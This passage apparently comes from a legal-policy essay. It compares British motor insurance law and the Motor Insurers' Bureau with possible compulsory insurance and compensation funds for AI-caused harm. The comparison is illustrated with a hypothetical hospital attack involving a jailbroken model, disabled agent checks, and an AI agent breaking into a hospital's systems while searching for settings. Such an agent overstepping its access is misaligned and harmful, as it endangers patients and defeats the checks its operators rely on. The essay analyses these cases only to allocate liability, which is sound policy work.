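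If the car had hit a person, she would still have received compensation from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), the industry body that pays for uninsured drivers. The property insurer couldn't claim from the MIB, which does not reimburse other insurers. According to the High Court, the MIB's rules generally make the car's insurer pay injured people's claims on its behalf, so the money comes from the same insurer anyway.

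American law protects victims much less. Most states require drivers to have liability insurance, but only for small amounts. California's minimum is $30,000 for one person's injuries, which is 0.3% of the patient's damages. Policies usually exclude intentional harm, and state courts disagree about whether compulsory insurance laws override that exclusion. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 1964 that the state's law did, but such courts often protect the victim only up to the compulsory minimum. Many Americans instead buy cover against uninsured drivers as part of their own policies.

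### Self-driving cars with altered software

The existing law closest to the hospital case is the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which addresses owners who alter a vehicle's software. It applies to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully. Its main liability rule, section 2, has been in force since April 2021.

Section 2 makes the insurer liable for the harm when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the driver was careless or that the software was defective. Under the 1988 Act, by contrast, the insurer pays only what some person is liable for. Section 2 also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused.

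Section 4 lets a policy exclude harm caused directly by software alterations the policy prohibits, if an insured person made them or knew about them. The policy can also exclude harm from a failure to install safety-critical updates. Both exclusions apply only to harm "suffered by an insured person", meaning someone whose use of the vehicle the policy covers. Section 2 bans every other exclusion, so an insurer cannot pay a pedestrian less because the software was altered. Only her own carelessness or the £1.2 million limit on property damage can reduce her claim.

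After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from the insured person who made the alteration or knew about it, "to the extent provided for by the policy". If the policy has no recovery clause, the insurer can't recover anything this way. An insured driver who is not the policyholder has to repay the insurer only if he knew that the policy prohibited the alteration.

Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the pedestrian becomes liable to the insurer in the same way. If a garage sold the owner the altered software, for example, the insurer could sue the garage for negligence. It could also sue the manufacturer if the original software was defective. These claims might be very hard to prove, but the pedestrian would already have been paid.

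| Injured person | Who altered the software | What the insurer owes | Whom the insurer can pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | The owner, against the policy's terms | All her injury damages, and property damage up to the limit | The owner, as far as the policy provides, and anyone else liable to her |
| Pedestrian | A stranger, without the owner's knowledge | The same | The stranger, and the manufacturer if it is liable |
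| Owner | The owner, against the policy's terms | Nothing, if the policy excludes it | Nobody |
| Another insured driver, who did not know of the prohibition | The owner, against the policy's terms | All the injury damages | Anyone else liable to that driver |

Suppose an owner disables a limit that keeps his car from driving itself in heavy rain. The car hits a pedestrian, causing £5 million of harm, and wrecks a shopfront worth £1.5 million. The insurer pays the pedestrian in full and the shopkeeper £1.2 million. If the policy has a suitable clause, the insurer can claim the £6.2 million back from the owner, though he probably can't pay that much. The owner may get nothing for his own injuries.

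If a privately owned car has no insurance, section 2 of the Act makes nobody liable, and there may be no careless driver for the victim to sue. The Motor Insurers' Bureau says in *What we're delivering in 2026* that it plans to help close the gaps for victims when technology rather than a driver is at fault.

### Drivers without insurance and drivers nobody finds

Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover in Britain must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a non-profit company. Under its 2015 agreement with the government, the *MIB Uninsured Agreement*, it pays victims who have won a judgment against a driver and have not received the full amount within seven days. The victim must bring the MIB into the lawsuit and transfer the judgment to it so that it can pursue the driver. The MIB does not pay passengers who knew the car was stolen or uninsured, and it caps payments for property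 damage.

If nobody can identify the driver, the victim has nobody to sue. She applies instead to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which has to investigate, according to the MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement*. In 2024, new hit-and-run claims outnumbered new uninsured-driver claims by 14,712 to 8,206 (MIB, *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*).

The 2015 agreement excluded terrorism, but a 2017 supplementary agreement removed that exclusion. The law firm Keoghs warned in *Motor insurance update* that this could be significant for insurers after several vehicle attacks in Europe. British motor insurers now jointly pay for crimes as deliberate as the one against the hospital.

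In 2024 the Motor Insurers' Bureau paid more than £400 million to settle the claims of more than 34,000 people. It recovered £17.8 million, less than 5% of that sum, from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts. Insurers fund the rest through a levy, which a minister told Parliament came to about £507 million in 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Motor Insurance*, 2026). Careful drivers ultimately bear this cost through their premiums. Claims involving uninsured drivers accounted for about 2.2% of the average premium.

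The levy stays small because most drivers are insured and police can check whether a car is insured. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) reports that British police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, although people still drive an estimated 300,000 uninsured cars every day.

### AI insurance in 2026

Businesses have mostly relied on policies that do not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick gives the example of technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's products or services and could apply to a software failure. Such policies often exclude bodily injury, so they might not pay the patient.

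In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them. The broadest removes cover under a business's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from products liability cover. The definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content such as text or code.

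If the administrator's employer had the broadest exclusion in its policy, the insurer could refuse to pay because the patient's injury arose out of generative AI, even if she proved that the employer was careless to let one person disable every check. No provision like section 148 would prevent this.

The insurer Berkley has an even wider exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and people who manage other people's money. It applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so an insurer might invoke it even if an outside attacker was the only one using AI.

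Not all insurers have adopted these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes, told Insurance Journal that many insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that competition might persuade some to charge more for AI risks instead (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

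Exclusions can also help keep insurance available. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Testudo, which sells AI cover through Lloyd's of London, insures businesses against bodily injury that results from someone relying on or interacting with AI output. The patient did neither, so an insurer could dispute her claim. According to Independent Agent, Testudo also declines to insure developers that sell generative AI as a service and companies that customise or modify foundation models. The developer and a commercial modifier in the hospital case would therefore need cover elsewhere. The insurer Munich Re and the specialist firm Armilla also offer AI policies.

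Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought AI-specific insurance policies. Her company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but her claim is plausible because the market is new.

#### Proposals to make cover compulsory

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with payments of up to €2 million for a death or injury. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability included neither, and the Commission abandoned it in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive does not make manufacturers buy insurance either, but it lets member states create compensation schemes, which a levy like the MIB's could fund.

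Among the American proposals, Weil's compulsory insurance for developers would require the patient to win a case against the developer first, whereas Yoshikawa's social insurance would pay her whoever was at fault. British motor insurance combines elements of both. Victims usually have to show that the driver was liable, but not that he could pay or had followed the terms of his policy.

### The hospital case under a motor-style scheme

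If a country adopted the British motor insurance rules for AI, users of capable models would need insurance against injuring outsiders. A user's breach of the policy would not affect an outsider's claim, and an industry bureau would pay if the user had no policy or could not be traced.

If the attacker jailbroke a hosted model and had insurance, his insurer would pay the patient $10 million, even if the policy prohibited jailbreaks. The insurer would then claim the money back and recover at most $0.5 million. If he had no insurance, which seems much more likely, the bureau would do the same. The bureau would also pay if he had fine-tuned an open-weight model and disappeared.

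The administrator who switches off the agent's checks is like someone who takes a company van without permission and runs a person over. The employer's insurer would pay the injured woman and could then claim from him. It could also claim from the employer if the employer had allowed the misuse or broken a policy condition, such as a requirement to keep the approval step on.

A rule like section 5 of the 2018 Act would then let the insurer or bureau sue any careless company in the chain. In the table's example, a developer has 20% of the fault and a separate hosting company has 10%.

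| | Patient receives | Attacker pays | Developer pays | Host pays | Insurer or bureau bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies were careful | $10 million | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 | $9.5 million |
| Both were careless, several liability | $10 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | $1 million | $6.5 million |
| Both were careless, joint and several liability | $10 million | $0.5 million | $6.33 million | $3.17 million | $0 |

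The patient gets the full amount in every row, and a careful developer does not have to pay for the attack. Without the scheme, the patient would collect $0.5 million in the first row and $3.5 million in the second.

She might also be paid sooner. By the end of 2024, the MIB was settling claims in an average of 271 days, though many of them are far simpler than hers. The Raines have waited more than a year for a ruling on who was at fault.

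Sharing a $9.5 million loss from one attack among 100 million insured accounts would cost each account less than 10 cents. A thousand such attacks in a year would cost each account $95, and many people would have reason to avoid buying the insurance.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

#### No number plates

The authorities can enforce motor insurance because cars have number plates and the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) keeps a database of policies. A police officer can check a car at the roadside and seize it if it is uninsured. The provider of a hosted model could refuse to open an account without proof of insurance, but nobody can check whether the owner of an altered open-weight model is insured. Most attackers would probably be uninsured, so an AI equivalent of the MIB would have to pay ordinary claims as well as exceptional ones.

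Hit-and-run victims can be compensated without identifying the driver, but they can usually show that a vehicle hit them. A patient harmed by a cyberattack on a hospital may not know that the attacker used AI. Even if she does, the attacker might have succeeded without it. The bureau would have to investigate whether AI was used and made a difference in every claim, or pay for any serious cyberattack whether or not AI was involved. The second option is simpler and fairer to victims of ordinary hackers, but it is hard to justify charging AI companies for all the payouts.

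#### Losses that arrive together

Road accidents are mostly independent of one another, so insurers can predict a year's total claims fairly well. In 2024 the MIB paid an average of about £12,000 per victim across tens of thousands of claims.

Suppose 100,000 businesses buy AI insurance, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of causing a $10 million injury. They would cause an average of ten injuries a year, costing $100 million. If the injuries are independent, more than 25 would happen in one year less than once in 10,000 years, so an insurer with $250 million available is quite safe.

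Now suppose all the businesses use the same model, and half of the expected injuries come from a single weakness in it. Attackers exploit that weakness once every 200 years on average, harming 1,000 people. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in a year with an attack, the insurer owes $10 billion. The insurer would have to charge premiums that cover the cost of holding that much capital, or exclude such attacks from coverage.

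Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A cap on the payout for each event would make the cover easier to sell, as the £1.2 million limit on property damage does in motor insurance, but victims of the largest attacks would then get only part of their losses.

#### Users in other countries

Under the Green Card system, which has 47 member countries, the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) handles claims for accidents that foreign vehicles cause in Britain and recovers the cost from the driver's home country. AI attackers can cause harm from abroad, as Microsoft found when it traced members of Storm-2139, but there is no foreign bureau to reimburse claims against them.

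The victim's country could pay her from its own fund, as Britain does for victims of untraced drivers, and finance the fund with a levy on every company selling AI services there. A foreign developer that only published free weights would pay nothing into the fund, however often attackers used its model.

#### Weaker reasons to be careful

People with insurance may take less care. Insurers' claims against their customers only partly offset this, because many customers can't repay them. The attacker would hardly change his behaviour, since he has little to lose. The greater danger is that a developer will neglect its safeguards if it expects a bureau to pay victims and never try to recover the money from it.

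If a bureau could recover its payouts from careless companies, they would keep much of their incentive to be careful. The bureau would be a stronger opponent than the patient because it could hire experts and compare evidence from many attacks. It could also use tests like FAR.AI's to charge companies according to the strength of their safeguards. Insurers would still struggle to price rare disasters, since such tests measure how easily safeguards fail and not how much harm follows.

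Insurers that have to pay harmed outsiders also have more reason to inspect their customers before selling a policy. Today an insurer can exclude AI and ignore the problem. Under a rule like section 148, it would want to see a business's logs and approval steps first.

### Insuring companies instead of users

Most of these difficulties come from trying to insure individual users. The 2018 Act already goes partway towards insuring the system, because it makes the insurer liable for accidents the vehicle causes when nobody is driving.

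The easiest place to start would be businesses that let AI agents act on other people's computer systems. These businesses are identifiable and control their agents' permissions, and regulators could check their insurance. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems while looking for missing settings, the insurer would pay any patient harmed without an argument about whether anyone could have foreseen the break-in. The cover would also apply if an employee had switched off the checks. It would not cover harm caused by an attacker working alone.

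Compulsory insurance for providers of hosted models would cover the case in which a user jailbreaks the model. Lawmakers could limit the cover to harm for which the provider is legally liable, and forbid insurers to exclude jailbreaks or generative AI. The patient would still have to prove that the provider was careless, but if she did, she could be sure of collecting the damages. The insurance would make little difference if a rich developer hosted the model, and much more if a small company did.

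A more generous version would make the provider's insurer pay whenever a user of the service injured an outsider. That amounts to strict liability for misuse, so it faces Ramakrishnan's objection that providers would withhold useful capabilities. They would withhold less if the rule covered only serious bodily injury. Hay and Spier's reasoning supports such a rule better for hosted models, because their providers can turn away dangerous customers.

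Companies that rent out the machines needed for the largest open-weight models could ask customers for proof of insurance, much as a car rental company checks a driver's licence. That would affect Kimi K3 but not a smaller model run on someone's own computer. A patient harmed in an attack using such a smaller model would need a compensation fund. If AI companies alone financed it, customers of hosted models would pay for harm done with open-weight ones. Insured British drivers similarly pay for harm done by uninsured drivers, but those are a small minority.

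For disasters, American nuclear law offers a better model than motor insurance. Each operator of a large reactor has to buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, which brings the total to more than $15 billion. Leading AI developers are also few, identifiable and mostly wealthy, so a similar duty would be practical for them. It would also give each developer a reason to care about the others' safeguards. The contributions would still be capped, and the government would have to decide whether to pay for damage above the cap.
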